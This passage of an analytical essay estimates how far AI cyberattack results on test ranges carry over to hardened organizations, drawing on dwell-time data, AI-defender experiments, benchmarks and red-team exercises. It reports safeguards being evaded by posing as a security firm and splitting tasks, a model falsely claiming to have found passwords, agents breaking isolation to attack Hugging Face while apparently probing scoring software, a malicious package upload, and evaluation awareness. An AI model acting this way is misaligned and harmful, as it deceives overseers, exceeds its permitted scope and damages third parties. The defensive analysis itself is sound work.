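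The median covers very different attackers. Endigest, an automated summary of the report, gives 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers got themselves hired. Criminals seeking a ransom tend to move much faster. One group often breaks in and passes the access to another, and the median hand-off time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). If an analyst leaves a minor-looking alert for an hour, a different and more dangerous attacker may therefore have access by then.

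It is tempting to compare the 14 days with GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours in Zero Energy and conclude that defenders have no chance. But Mandiant's cases are a biased sample, and the biases work in both directions:

- Companies hire Mandiant for serious intrusions. If a SOC removes an attacker after twenty minutes, there is usually no case, so the figure is probably too high for organizations with good monitoring.
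- Intrusions that nobody has discovered are missing altogether. Including them would raise the median, perhaps by a lot for espionage.
- Ransomware attackers announce themselves when they encrypt the files. In those cases a short dwell time reflects the attacker's schedule and says nothing good about the defender.

Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a news summary, reports that victims detected the breach internally in 52% of cases and learned of it from an outside party in 34%. A hardened organization with its own hunters presumably does better, but Mandiant's data can't show how much better. Dwell time also excludes the time it takes to evict the intruder after discovery.

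### Stopping an attack without stopping the company

An experiment can compare the same attack with and without defenders, which incident data can't do. But AISI's spring 2026 ranges had no active defenders, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops AI security software, and its partners ran three experiments with AI defenders.

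Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set AI teams against each other on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. Each team had one agent defending its copy of the same vulnerable machine while another attacked the opposing team's copy. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The teams played 23 matches of 15 minutes each, producing 46 team results.

| What the team achieved | Teams out of 46 | Share |
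|---|---|---|
| Got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Repaired at least one flaw in its own machine | 25 | 54.3% |
| Repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and had no intruder | 7 | 15.2% |

In the matches between AI agents, defense looks easier than attack if repairing any flaw counts as success. The difference disappears when the defender must also keep the services running, because agents often broke one thing while repairing another. With 46 results, the remaining gaps between attack and defense could easily be chance. The matches lasted fifteen minutes, which is too short for most intrusions, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. They mainly tested quick repairs to a single machine and included little of the work of a security operations center (SOC).

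A more ambitious test has the same problem. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack several networks, first undefended and then with an AI defender. The paper summarizes the attacker's success as 41% to 100% without defenders and 0% to 55% with them.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defender with control of all machines |
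|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one-hour limit | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| 30 machines, one-hour limit | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 |
| Enterprise range, about 20 machines | 11 machines in 4.2 hours | | 6 machines in 12.2 hours (Opus 4.6); 11 in 4.8 hours (alias2-mini) |
| Military range, about 15 machines | 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions | | 0 in 6.9 hours (Opus 4.6); 0 in 4.7 hours (alias2-mini) |

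The names in brackets are the models that ran the defense. Alias2-mini is a small model that Alias Robotics built for customers who can't send their data to a cloud service.

The 55% comes from the enterprise range, where the attacker took six machines from a defended network, compared with eleven when nobody defended it. The summary figure of "0% to 55%" covers only the better set-ups in the study, so it doesn't describe AI defenders in general. A defender on a single machine barely helped in the 30-machine network, and when alias2-mini defended the enterprise range, the attacker took as many machines as it did with no defender.

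Some of the zeros are also less impressive than they look. In the 30-machine network, the defenders set the firewalls to refuse all connections. That made every server unreachable, which stops an attacker but would also stop the company's staff and customers. A hardened organization can cut off one server for an afternoon if it has planned for that, but it can hardly cut off all of them whenever something looks suspicious.

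### An enterprise range and a military range

The enterprise and military ranges come from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. The enterprise range imitates a technology company whose equipment and monitoring tools still have default passwords. The military range imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency, each with its own Active Directory forest, firewalls and stronger passwords. In both ranges, the defender had administrator passwords for every machine, a description of the network and a 30-minute head start.

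In the enterprise range, the Opus 4.6 defender changed all the domain passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring system unchanged. The attacker logged in to that system and found records of the commands the defender had used to set the new domain passwords. It then used one of those passwords to take over the domain. The alias2-mini defender detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but never changed the passwords. Four hours in, it locked itself out of its own machine.

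In the military range, the Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and had blocked it 16 minutes later. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count this as a reduction from 16 compromised machines to none. But they stopped that run after 6.9 hours, and the attacker had needed about 48 hours to compromise 16 machines without a defender present. In its first session without a defender, which lasted 4.2 hours, it compromised three, so a fairer comparison is three machines to none. The alias2-mini defender also lost no machines, although it never noticed the attacker and had mistakenly put its firewall rules on its own computer. In that run, the strong passwords and the limits on repeated login attempts were the main protection.

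Each defended set-up in these two ranges ran only once per defender model. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) did more runs in a follow-up study, *Synthetic APTs*. They instructed Opus 4.6 to imitate five well-known state-backed groups, including Russia's APT28 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each group attacked both ranges against both defender models, for a total of 20 runs of about six hours each. The attacker compromised 2 to 12 machines in each of the ten runs on the enterprise range. By the study's count, the defense held or reached a stalemate in all ten runs on the military range.

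The split is slightly less clear than that, because two runs ended with two machines lost, which fits neither of the study's definitions. The study defines a compromise as the attacker controlling the domain or at least three machines, and a successful defense as losing at most one machine. Balassone and colleagues counted the enterprise run as a compromise. They counted the military run as defended because the attacker broke through after the defender's session had ended. The difference between the two ranges is still large.

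Detection had little to do with how far the attacker got. In the enterprise range, the defender noticed the attacker in seven of ten runs, five times within an hour, and lost machines in all of them. The fastest detection, after 8 minutes, came in the run where the attacker took all 12 machines. In one military run, the attacker made no progress even though the defender never noticed it.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout determined the outcome and that changing the default passwords on security tools was the most useful thing a defender did. They can't fully separate the two effects, because the military range had both stronger segmentation and better passwords. Testing the enterprise range with the military range's passwords, and vice versa, would show which mattered more.

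In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the tool the defenders used to manage and inspect their machines, and ran its own commands through it. In the logs, these commands look like ordinary administration. Before crediting a target with good monitoring, a reader should therefore check who can log in to the monitoring system. If the ordinary Windows domain controls those logins, an attacker who has the domain Administrator's hash, which was the objective in Zero Energy, could probably read the defenders' alerts and issue commands in their name.

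### Why AI defenders can't stand in for an expert team

None of these experiments put a human team in the same range against the same attacker, so nobody knows whether the AI defenders were better or worse than a good SOC. There are reasons to expect either result.

The AI defenders had advantages that real teams lack. They knew when the exercise would begin and had half an hour to prepare. They could change any password or firewall rule without asking anyone, and no customers complained when a server went offline. They didn't need sleep and had no other alerts to handle. But they also made mistakes that an experienced team would be less likely to make, such as locking themselves out or protecting the wrong machine. A team that knows its network can also learn things that aren't in the logs, such as that a technician says he was on holiday that week.

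Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to be stealthy, but it still scanned the network openly and guessed passwords thousands of times, and they acknowledge that this probably makes the defenders look better than they are. Opus 4.6 is also weaker than the models that solved Zero Energy, and on average it completed only half the steps in The Last Ones. An AI defender that holds off Opus 4.6 for seven hours might do much worse against GPT-6.2 Astra, though a stronger model could also run the defense.

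Commercial interests favor the same result in several of these studies. Alias Robotics benefits if AI defenders look useful, especially its own small model, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* was written partly by employees of CYBER RANGES, which supplied two of the networks. Balassone and colleagues declare no competing interests in *Synthetic APTs*, although several of them work for Alias Robotics and the study tests its model. Both papers nevertheless report the defenders' failures in detail, and these are probably the most reliable part of the evidence, since the companies had no reason to exaggerate them.

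The experiments suggest that active defense can change the outcome of an attack completely or not at all. How far to discount a test result should therefore depend on what the target's SOC has shown it can do, for example in exercises, and not on an AI defender's score.

### The race between attacker and defender

Even without good data, a simple calculation shows how much the speed of a response matters. Suppose that defenders stop half of all intrusions within M hours, and half of the remaining ones in each further M hours. An attack that needs T hours then finishes before anyone stops it with probability

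P = 2^(−T/M)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with M as the half-life. It follows from assuming that the attacker's chance of being stopped (evicted or blocked for good) in the next hour is the same however long the attack has been going on.

The table applies it to three run times from Zero Energy: GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest and median times, and GPT-6 Astra's median time. The values of M are assumptions, because nobody has measured M for a hardened organization facing these models.

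| Assumed M | 5.3 hours | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 40% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| 24 hours | 86% | 64% | 29% |
| 14 days | 99% | 97% | 92% |

The last row uses Mandiant's median dwell time for illustration only, because that figure comes from a biased sample and measures time to discovery rather than eviction. A defender that slow would hardly affect either model. A defender with a half-life of four hours would stop most attacks that take either model's median time, but a fast run would still get through 40% of the time. Using only the median run time therefore somewhat understates the danger.

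With M at 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run is more than twice as likely as GPT-6 Astra's to finish against the same defender. Both models succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy, so their success rates there don't show this difference.

T must include all the time the attacker needs at the target. Copying a terabyte of model weights at 10 megabits per second takes 9.3 days, which lengthens a 15.4-hour attack to about 239 hours. If M is 24 hours, this cuts the attacker's chance of success from 64% to 0.1%, but if M is 14 days, the chance is still 61%. A transfer limit therefore does little to protect an organization that takes weeks to notice an intruder.

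M has to include triage, investigation and eviction, so the detection times from *Synthetic APTs* shouldn't be used for it in the formula. Thirteen of the 20 runs have a detection time, with a median of about 30 minutes. If M were half an hour, the formula would give almost any attack little chance of success, but in the enterprise range, detecting the attacker didn't necessarily stop it. An organization can estimate M only from exercises or incidents that it followed to the end.

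The chance of being stopped changes during an attack. An attacker who scans the whole network in the first hour is most at risk then, and much less at risk later when using a stolen administrator account. The chance also depends on when the SOC is staffed. If it works only office hours, an attack that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and takes 42.6 hours ends at lunchtime on Sunday, before anyone has read the first alert.

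M also depends on how much noise the attacker makes, so a company that measures a four-hour half-life in exercises against noisy attackers can't assume the same value for quiet ones. A slower attack can have a better chance of success, even though the formula favors faster attacks when M is fixed. Suppose an attacker stretches the work from 15.4 hours to 60 by guessing fewer passwords and acting only when the real administrators are at work. If this raises M from 4 hours to 48, the chance of finishing rises from 7% to 42%. AISI's test in Zero Energy didn't measure whether the Astra models can do this.

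Finally, defenders miss some intrusions entirely, and waiting longer doesn't help with those. If q is the share they never notice, the formula becomes

P = q + (1 − q) × 2^(−T/M)

The table of detection times in *Synthetic APTs* shows that the defender never noticed the attacker in four of 20 runs, though the text mentions only three. If q is 0.2, purely as an illustration, and M is 4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would finish 26% of the time instead of 7%, and GPT-6 Astra's would finish 20% of the time instead of under 0.1%. A SOC that misses one intrusion in five can't push the attacker's chance of finishing below 20% by responding faster. It would have to collect better logs, write better rules or hunt for intruders that its alerts don't reveal.

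## What attacks on real systems add to the test results

Testers build ranges for models to attack, whereas real systems exist for other reasons and have whatever defenses their owners could afford and maintain. Attacks on real systems are therefore a useful check on range results. Each kind of evidence provides only a partial check, because some of it covers single products, some involves defenders who had agreed not to interfere, and many real intrusions become public only because the attacker succeeded.

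### FrontierCyber: current products without planted flaws

Irregular released its FrontierCyber benchmark in late June 2026, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Each challenge gives a model a real system, such as a phone or a database server, along with a fixed starting position and an objective. The objective might be to read a protected file, or to build a web page that runs the model's code in the browser of anyone who opens it. Success reveals a hidden string, as in a CTF, but nobody has planted a flaw or chosen an attack route.

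Irregular's *FrontierCyber* also describes how the testers record partial progress. In one example, they install an app with a unique name on a phone and give the model access only to the browser. A browser has no legitimate way to find out which other apps are on the phone. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a leak, even if it never reaches the objective.

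When a challenge has no planted flaw, nobody knows beforehand how hard it is. Irregular therefore predicts the difficulty from features such as how closely researchers have already examined the software, what access the model starts with and how many flaws it would probably have to combine. It then sorts the challenges into four difficulty bands.

| Band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
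| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The improvement from one model to the next is large. The bands are forecasts of difficulty rather than measured properties of the products, and they aren't very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in the lower three, and Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones.

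Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each failed all seven Elite challenges. If these had been no harder for Astra than the Hard ones, it would have failed all seven about 3% of the time, so they probably are harder. The same calculation gives 27% for Sol, so its failures are hardly any evidence that the Elite challenges are harder. Astra's failures don't show that such targets are out of its reach, because a model that solves one Elite challenge in four would still fail all seven 13% of the time.

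Some challenges use an old version of a program with a publicly known flaw, which the model has to turn into a working attack. The total of 86 combines these with challenges on current versions, where the model has to find a flaw itself. For an organization that patches quickly, only the challenges on current versions matter much.

### Hardened products and hardened organizations

Astra's discoveries show how much a test's setting affects what a success means. Astra found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript and used it to run its own code. Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox for this challenge, so on an ordinary computer an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. Astra did escape a hardened browser's sandbox in OpenAI's own expert-led tests, but that was a separate test, so the two results don't amount to one complete attack.

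The second discovery was a flaw in a widely used open-source database that was still present in the latest version. It let an attacker who could reach the server over the network run commands with the database program's privileges. At the pump manufacturer, any infected laptop could probably reach such a server. In a strictly segmented network, the attacker would first need to control one of the few machines allowed to connect to the server.

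The third was on an up-to-date phone, where an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. The phone's protections failed, but this flaw would be of little use in most attacks on a company.

Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." According to Socket, OpenAI's experts had seen Astra develop a working attack on a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. Socket warns against confusing the two evaluations. Both findings are about products, but a hardened organization also decides which machines can reach the product, what a stolen account is allowed to do, and who is alerted when the product behaves strangely. FrontierCyber keeps many of the technical protections but doesn't yet test whether a model can avoid alerts, which Irregular mentions only as a possible extension.

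A new flaw in a common product can matter a great deal to a hardened organization, because its staff use the same phones, browsers and databases as everyone else. If an attack needs such a flaw, a FrontierCyber success is better evidence that an AI can complete that step than a success on a range with outdated software, but the other steps need separate evidence.

### The flat Evasion score

Irregular also tested both models on 22 smaller tasks in three areas. Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the third area, Evasion, the average rose only from 51% to 52%.

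This is a reason to think a capable SOC would reduce Astra's success more than the range results suggest, but not a strong one, because there are few tasks. Astra never solved two of the 22, and both must be Evasion tasks, since it solved every non-Evasion task in every run. A few very difficult tasks can keep an average flat while a model improves on the others. The tasks are also short and well defined, whereas an intruder at a real company has to stay unnoticed for hours or days by people who may change what they look for.

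Irregular found a much larger improvement on CyScenarioBench, its benchmark of long, multistage attacks. The average success rate rose from 27% to 59%, and Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The evidence that Astra also became quieter is weak.

### Later models

OpenAI has since released stronger models. It launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws, on 5 November 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*), and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra had already met it, so the classification doesn't show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is, or whether it could solve an Elite challenge. The best public comparison of the two Astra models is still Zero Energy, where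 GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster.

Even if GPT-6.2 Astra had a FrontierCyber score, it might not be comparable with Astra's 86. Software makers repair flaws and researchers publish new ones, so the same challenge can become harder or easier within months. Irregular therefore compares models only when they are tested at the same time and on the same snapshot, meaning a fixed set of challenges and software versions. It advises against comparing a June run with a September run, even on one snapshot.

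OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared to recognize when it was being tested (evaluation awareness) more often than its predecessor did. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in a real attack. This makes evidence from real systems more valuable, but the finding alone doesn't show whether test scores are too high or too low.

### AI agents and professionals on a university network

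The best controlled study of a complete real network used much older models. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten security professionals and several AI agents search for flaws in the computer science networks of a large research university. These networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, five of which were reachable only through the university's VPN (an encrypted connection for authorized users). The professionals and the agents all started with a student account and a machine running Kali Linux.

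Lin and colleagues built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model divides the work among other models that run in parallel, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The researchers tested one version that used only GPT-5 and another that combined several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 counted, to match the time the professionals had.

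A critical flaw earned eight points and a trivial one earned one, with extra points for flaws that were hard to find and exploit. A flaw earned fewer points if the participant confirmed that it existed but did not show what an attacker could do with it.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
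| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's programming agent) with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent (a simpler research agent) with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall. Its rank doesn't depend much on the unusual scoring system, since it would also have come second on severity alone and third on technical complexity alone. But each version ran only once, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small for statistical tests. Stanford's AI institute and OpenAI funded the work, OpenAI through an unrestricted gift.

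The study also reports results on Cybench, a set of CTF challenges. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, which stopped after just under two hours while ARTEMIS kept going. The CTF score therefore missed most of what determined success on the real network. It would have led a reader to underestimate GPT-5 in good software, so a realistic target doesn't always make a model look worse.

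ARTEMIS and the professionals also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS overlooked because it handled graphical pages badly. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server-management device that none of the professionals did. Modern browsers would not load the device's page, and the professionals gave up. An organization that has passed a test by human experts may still have flaws that an AI agent would find.

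### What the university's defenders did

The university wasn't an easy target by ordinary standards. It required monthly vulnerability scans and firewalls on individual machines, plus intrusion detection, EDR and central logging on its more sensitive systems. Even so, every professional found at least one critical flaw that gave control of a system, often because a device still had its factory password. One of ARTEMIS's valid findings was a research server already hosting malware.

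The IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that the security systems would normally have blocked. A member of the research team also watched every agent and could stop it. The alarms worked, but the defenders had agreed not to act on them, so the agents, as on a static range, faced no defenders trying to stop them. The flags show that at least part of the activity was visible, and an ordinary response might have stopped some of it. Lin and colleagues plan to connect the defenders' monitoring tools to their own logs in later studies, which could show how much.

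The task was also narrower than an intrusion. Participants looked for as many serious flaws as they could find, but did not have to reach a particular secret or remove data. ARTEMIS usually submitted a flaw and moved on, while the best professionals used the flaws they found to get further into the network. The study is good evidence that AI agents can find weaknesses in a large, untidy real network, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they can get from such a weakness to a well-protected objective.

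### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

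Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company and by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude sometimes claimed to have found working passwords when it hadn't, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

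This case is unusually useful because it includes failures. If "a small number" means three or four, the success rate was about 10% to 13% of the organizations attacked. That is well below the rates in many ranges, but the gap isn't a measurement of what real defenses achieve, for several reasons:

- Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts as it discovered them, so some organizations may have escaped only because the campaign ended early.
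- The account doesn't describe each victim's defenses, so nobody can tell whether the organizations that held out were better protected or simply less interesting to the attackers.
- The models were about a year older than those that solved Zero Energy.
- The attackers had to work around safeguards, which AISI disabled in its tests.

Anthropic published no technical traces that outside researchers could use to check its account of the campaign, and some of them criticized it for that. It discovered the campaign by monitoring use of its own product. An attacker who runs a stolen or freely available model on their own computers wouldn't face this monitoring, so the victim's SOC would have to notice the attack.

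### Unauthorized intrusions in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organizations during tests without being told to attack them. In the largest known case, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Hugging Face knew about the intrusion within five days of its start, while OpenAI took nine days to connect the intrusion to its own test. Five days is shorter than the 14-day median dwell time that Mandiant reports, but longer than the attack, which lasted about three days.

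METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident independently and published its findings in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

A range result for a single agent doesn't measure an attack by hundreds of agents. They can explore many routes at once and finish sooner, which leaves the defenders less time, and the SOC may have to remove them from many places at the same time. But they will also tend to produce more alerts. Whether the larger number helps the attacker overall depends on the defender, so multiplying the single-agent success rate by the number of agents doesn't give a sound estimate.

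Anthropic had similar incidents on a smaller scale. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations that began in April. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed these cases on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest evaluation.

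These intrusions show that current models can get into real organizations whose networks nobody prepared for a test. This weakens the objection that range results come only from artificial networks. But the agents didn't choose victims for the strength of their defenses, so we can't infer from these incidents how often the same agents would have got into an SL3 or SL4 organization.

### Why failed attacks are missing

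Published incidents are a biased sample, as Mandiant's cases are, because failed attacks rarely become public.

Suppose attackers use AI against 1,000 well-defended companies and get into 20 of them. Half of the victims notice, and four publish an account. A reader sees four successes and no failures, and would see the same four accounts if the attackers had tried only 40 companies and got into 20. The success rate is 2% in the first case and 50% in the second, but the reader can't tell which is right from the four accounts, however detailed they are.

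Successful attacks can also go unreported, even when the victim discovers them, because some victims have legal or commercial reasons to keep quiet. Victims often can't tell whether AI was involved, since their logs record the commands but not whether a person or a model chose them. An AI-run intrusion may therefore appear in the statistics as an ordinary one.

It isn't obvious which way published incidents bias the picture overall. Unreported failures make attackers look too successful if a reader treats published cases as typical. But some successful attacks are never discovered, so a reader who takes a lack of published breaches as proof that hardened organizations are safe will overrate their defenses. Published incidents are most useful for showing that an attack is possible and which route the attacker took.

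FrontierCyber and the ARTEMIS study have less of this problem because the testers recorded every attempt. AI companies' logs of their own products can also include attacks that failed. A company that investigates a campaign could publish the number of organizations attacked, the number breached and the stage at which each failed attempt ended. Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign gives the number attacked and a rough figure for the number breached.

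### Human teams against mature organizations

The most detailed public evidence on attacks against whole organizations with staffed defenses is about human attackers. CISA's red teams use the methods of real intruders to attack organizations that have requested it, and CISA publishes accounts of some of these exercises. Usually only a few trusted people at the organization know about the exercise, so it also tests how the regular defenders respond.

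| Organization | How far the team got | What stopped or slowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Large critical infrastructure organization (account published in 2023) | Across several sites, to machines next to the most sensitive systems | A second login check, strong passwords, segmentation, and the end of the exercise |
| Critical infrastructure organization (November 2024) | Control of the Windows domain and several sensitive systems | Endpoint software that the team hadn't known about; defenders who removed some of its access |
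| Federal agency (July 2024) | Control of the Windows domain, then a partner organization | Separate logins between one enclave and the Windows network |

The first organization is the closest to a hardened one. It regularly paid for tests and fixed the problems they found, and CISA described its security as mature. The red team examined more than three million of the organization's internet addresses without finding an easy way in, so it used phishing to get onto workstations at two sites. The team obtained the password hashes of 610 service accounts, which programs use to log in, but couldn't crack any of them.

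The team nevertheless moved through the network until it reached computers that connected to the sensitive systems. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, kept it out of one system, and it ran out of time to carry out its plan for another. The defenders noticed none of this, even when the team made its activity conspicuous to provoke a reaction. The organization's preventive controls protected it more than its monitoring did. This case shows that a mature organization does not necessarily have a fast SOC.

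In the November 2024 account, the monitoring worked better. The team sent malicious programs to employees, and one employee ran two of them. The workstations had two endpoint security products. The team had prepared for the one it could identify from outside, but the other blocked both programs. The team then got in through a web shell, a small program for controlling a web server remotely, which an earlier security test had left behind. The team still took over the domain, although defenders later discovered some of its activity and cut off much of its access, which forced it to spend time regaining entry.

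The controls that stopped the teams required a second proof of identity, a separate set of credentials, or advance knowledge of the endpoint software, which the teams didn't have. In two of the three exercises, the team found another route. So if a range lacked one of these controls, it is useful to ask whether the target has also closed the other routes.

CISA's three published exercises don't support an estimate of how often human attackers succeed, let alone AI. They aren't a random sample, because CISA has good reason to publish exercises that contain lessons for others, and an exercise in which the team made no progress would contain fewer. The three organizations also lacked some of the strongest defenses in RAND's top levels, as far as the published accounts show.

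Zero Energy had no SOC, which is a reason to lower the success rate from the range when applying it to a network that has one, but not to lower it to zero. The result would have no bearing on such a network only if a SOC stopped nearly every capable attacker. CISA's teams got past the staff of organizations that had invested heavily in security, and in the exercise against the most mature of them, nobody noticed.

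An AI agent might fail where a person succeeds, which weakens the comparison with people. CISA's teams worked patiently and quietly, and Astra's Evasion score suggests that working quietly isn't one of its strengths. A defense that people have beaten by entering a building or befriending an employee may also hold against an agent without human accomplices. But the teams in these exercises got in through phishing, exposed servers and carelessly stored passwords, all of which a model could try remotely. Assigning defenses along those routes a pass-through probability of zero would require evidence that AI agents do worse than people. The ARTEMIS study found that older models were about as good as skilled professionals at finding the weaknesses.

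## How to calculate a discount for a hardened target

A discount lowers a test's success rate to estimate the rate against a better-defended target. The simplest method multiplies the test's rate by the attacker's chance of getting past each defense the test lacked. Nobody has measured most of those chances, so the result depends on assumptions. People also tend to overlook that one weakness may let an attacker past several defenses at once, which can raise the estimate fifteenfold.

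### Sampling error and the realism gap

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs, but that doesn't establish a success rate of 100%. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would also win twelve runs in a row 28% of the time. The usual lower bound is the rate r at which twelve straight successes would happen only 5% of the time:

r¹² = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.78

The true rate on that range is therefore probably above 78%, the one-sided 95% lower bound. The two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions, starts at 74%.

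Sampling error can thus reduce the estimate by about a fifth. A hundred successes in a hundred runs would raise the lower bound to 97%, but those runs still wouldn't measure the effect of a SOC or an approval rule that the range didn't have. A confidence interval doesn't account for this realism gap, which can reduce the estimate by a factor of a hundred or more.

### The chain formula

The formula for the discounted success rate is

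P = R × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here R is the success rate on the range, and each p is the pass-through probability of one missing defense, which is the chance that an attacker who reaches that defense gets past it. Each p is conditional on the attacker having passed the earlier defenses.

A defense gets a factor below 1 only if it works at the target, the test lacked it, and the attack would have run into it. If the range had a weaker version of the defense, the factor covers only the additional protection. For example, Zero Energy had some segmentation, so the discount for a target's stricter segmentation should be smaller than if the test had used a flat network. An estimate for an attacker who starts outside the network should also include a factor for getting in.

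In this example, the pump manufacturer wins a military contract and puts all five defenses around its design server. An attacker already inside the network wants the drawings. The probabilities below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the arithmetic. Only 0.9 has some basis in data, since it lies between the 78% bound and the 100% that AISI observed.

| Factor | What has to happen | Assumed probability | Running product |
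|---|---|---|---|
| Range result | The attack works without the missing defenses | 0.9 | 90% |
| Hardware root of trust | The attacker manages without copying a protected key | 0.3 | 27% |
| Segmentation | The attacker finds a permitted connection to the design server | 0.5 | 13.5% |
| Multi-party authorization | The attacker misleads an approver or disables the rule | 0.2 | 2.7% |
| Egress limit | The drawings get out through a permitted destination | 0.4 | 1.1% |
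| SOC and threat hunting | Nobody evicts the attacker before that | 0.3 | 0.32% |

The SOC comes last because its factor covers the whole intrusion, including any delay the other four defenses cause. In the race calculation, this factor is 0.3 if defenders stop half of all intrusions within about nine hours and the attack takes GPT-6.2 Astra's median time.

The factor for each defense depends on how attackers got past the earlier ones. An approval rule may stop four out of five attackers who hold an ordinary account, which gives a factor of 0.2. But if the only way through the segmentation is to take over the Windows domain, and the approval system runs on that domain, the attackers who reach the rule can switch it off. The correct factor might then be 0.9. Asking the five responsible teams separately how good their defenses are and multiplying their answers would miss this.

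### Shared weaknesses

A shared weakness is a single fault that lets an attacker past several defenses. It might be an administration tool with rights on every machine, or one administrator account that can change the firewall, the approval list and the monitoring system.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the pump manufacturer has a weakness that bypasses all five defenses. The attacker then only has to do what the model did on the range:

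P = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.00324 = 4.8%

This is fifteen times the original estimate. The shared weakness contributes 4.5 percentage points, and multiplying the probabilities for the five defenses contributes the remaining 0.3. Even a 0.36% chance of a shared weakness, or about one in 280, would double the original estimate.

Most shared weaknesses bypass fewer than five defenses. If the fault defeats segmentation, authorization and the SOC but leaves the hardware keys and the egress limit working, the total is only 0.85%. A control is therefore worth more when it doesn't depend on the same accounts and machines as the others. An organization can look for such faults by listing what each defense relies on, including suppliers and people, and checking what appears more than once.

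Expert review reduces the chance of a shared weakness but doesn't remove it. AISI's review missed the router error that exposed Zero Energy's internal servers. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes an example from a real network, a CISA exercise in which the organization's SOC isolated all three machines that the red team first compromised. The team still gained control of the domain through a service account with far too many permissions. The faults were in settings, passwords and permissions, all of which the staff could have checked themselves, and CISA found no previously unknown software flaw.

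These cases make it hard to defend a value close to zero for a network that nobody has tested for such faults, but they don't show whether 5% is the right number.

### Which inputs decide the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column includes a 5% chance of a weakness that bypasses all five defenses, unless the row gives another value.

| Change | Chain alone | With a shared weakness |
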